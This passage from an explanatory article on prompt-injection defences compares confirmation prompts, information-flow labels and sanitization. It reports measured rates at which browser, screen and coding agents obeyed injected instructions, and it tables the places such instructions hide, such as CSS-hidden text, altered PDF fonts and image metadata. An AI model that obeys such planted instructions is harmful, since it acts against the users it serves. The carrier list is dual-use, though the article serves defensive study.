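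Asking a person to confirm actions works less well the more often the agent asks. Kolluri and colleagues describe confirmation fatigue, in which people see so many prompts that they approve them without thinking. In their WASP tests, the unprotected agent would have had to ask an average of between 1.0 and 3.7 times per task to upvote a post or leave a comment. The best argument for tracking labels even where a person has the final say is that if software can show that most actions are safe, people are more likely to pay some attention to the remaining prompts.

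The prompt shown to the user also has to be accurate, and the prompts from the coding agents that Choi and colleagues deceived were not. With Prudentia's labels, software decides when to ask the user, so an injection can't make the agent skip the question. But Prudentia's researchers leave the design of the prompt to future work and warn that attackers may try to manipulate what it displays.

Hidden text is a particular problem for endorsement. If Prudentia asked the buyer to endorse the supplier's price list, and the buyer checked it in a browser, they would see a harmless table and agree. The software would then relabel the whole file as trusted, including the white sentence. An endorsement prompt for files would therefore have to show the extracted view, preferably highlighting any text missing from the rendered view.

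### How often do browser agents still obey?

Most commercial agents rely on trained models and detectors more than on strict separation. The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, published in July 2026. Anthropic tested its models in 129 browser scenarios, with ten attempts at each, using attacks by red-teamers it employs to find weaknesses. The models read the pages through screenshots or extracted text, and the company chose scenarios in which the model always encountered the attack.

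| Model, with extended thinking | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios with a success | Successful attempts, auto mode | Scenarios with a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% | 1 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

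Auto mode combines probes that look for injections in what the agent reads with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls, so an attack has to get past both. Without safeguards, Mythos 5 obeyed injected instructions about thirty times as often as Sonnet 5, so a more capable model isn't necessarily more resistant. The results without safeguards don't describe the product, because Claude Cowork, the software Anthropic used for the test, always runs at least the probes.

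No attack succeeded in 129 scenarios, which is an excellent result, but the true success rate in similar scenarios could still be as high as about 2.3%. The test also included only attacks, so we can't tell from it how often auto mode blocks something the user wanted. Neither layer gives the kind of guarantee that labels do. Kolluri and colleagues cite work in which attackers easily bypassed a dozen defences that rely on a model's judgement. But Anthropic points out that its testers had more practice on the target than most real attackers get.

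Results were more mixed for agents that operate a computer through its screen. Anthropic used 14 scenarios and allowed 200 attempts at each. Attacks on Opus 4.8 with extended thinking succeeded in 7.14% of attempts without safeguards and 5.11% with probes. For Opus 5, the rates were 0.54% without safeguards and 0.25% with probes, and in each condition attacks succeeded in only one scenario. On coding tasks, where the agent reads text, probes lowered Opus 4.8's rate much more, from 7.03% to 2.09%. Probes may be less effective on images, which would be another reason not to rely on screenshots alone, but the two sets of scenarios also differ in other ways.

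The number of attempts can change these figures a great deal. For Claude Opus 4.6, an older model working through the screen, VentureBeat reports that a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards, while at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. With safeguards, the second figure was still 57.1%. If each attempt had an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be:

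1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Anthropic also tested other companies' models on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, which covers coding, tool use and screen-driven agents. A single attempt against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, at least one of 15 would succeed 38% of the time. The measured figure was 20.0%, presumably because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. After 15 attempts, the figure was 2.0% for Opus 5, 30.4% for the cheaper GPT-5.6 Terra and 43.9% for GPT-5.6 Luna, also a cheaper model.

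Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, made these measurements. It ran the other models through their public services, which may include safeguards, and its own models without any, so this difference doesn't favour Anthropic. It warns that the result for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro isn't comparable, because people had developed some of the attacks against that model.

These figures all predate autumn 2026, and the companies have since released stronger models, including Claude Mythos 5.2, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. In its report on Opus 5, The Decoder mentions both the zero result in the browser test and OpenAI's admission in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. These are compatible, because resisting every attack in a large test doesn't guarantee that an agent will resist the next one.

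### Which defence covers which carrier?

In the table below, "removed" means the carrier no longer brings the instruction to the model that chooses the agent's actions. "Reduced" means the instruction reaches that model less often or can do less harm. "Tested" means a study measured the effect or demonstrated an attack that got through, and "reasoned" means the entry follows only from how the defence works.

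The sanitization entries apply to a program that removes hidden parts and re-encodes images but does not judge what a sentence means. The information-flow control entries apply when the operator labels the whole page or file as untrusted. Most of the entries for information-flow control are "reduced" because a hidden instruction can still falsify the data that the quarantined model returns.

Sandboxed rendering would be rated "unaffected, reasoned" in every row. A format allowlist that refuses SVG files would be rated "reduced, reasoned" for SVG and "unaffected, reasoned" for everything else. The SVG rating is only "reduced" because SVG code can also arrive inside web pages and documents.

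| Carrier | Text-oriented filter | Sanitization | Render-only input | Information-flow control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTTP headers | Reduced, reasoned | Removed, reasoned | Removed, reasoned | Reduced, reasoned |
| HTML comments, data attributes and hidden form fields | Reduced, tested | Removed, reasoned | Removed, reasoned | Reduced, reasoned |
| Text hidden by CSS | Reduced, tested | Reduced, tested | Reduced, reasoned | Reduced, reasoned |
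| ARIA labels | Reduced, reasoned | Unaffected, tested | Removed, reasoned | Reduced, reasoned |
| Hidden text in PDFs | Reduced, tested | Reduced, tested | Reduced, reasoned | Reduced, reasoned |
| Altered PDF fonts and replacement text | Reduced, reasoned | Unaffected, reasoned | Removed, reasoned | Reduced, reasoned |
| SVG titles, descriptions and text outside the canvas | Reduced, reasoned | Removed if converted to PNG, reasoned | Removed, reasoned | Reduced, reasoned |
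| Image metadata | Reduced, reasoned | Removed, reasoned | Removed, reasoned | Reduced, reasoned |
| Visible text on a page | Reduced, tested | Unaffected, reasoned | Unaffected, tested | Reduced, tested |
| Faint text in images and text that appears after resizing | Unaffected, reasoned | Unaffected, reasoned | Unaffected, tested | Reduced, reasoned |
| Perturbations without text | Unaffected, reasoned | Unaffected, reasoned | Unaffected, tested | Reduced, reasoned |
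| Text that imitates page elements or another author | Unaffected, tested | Reduced, tested | Reduced, reasoned | Removed, tested |
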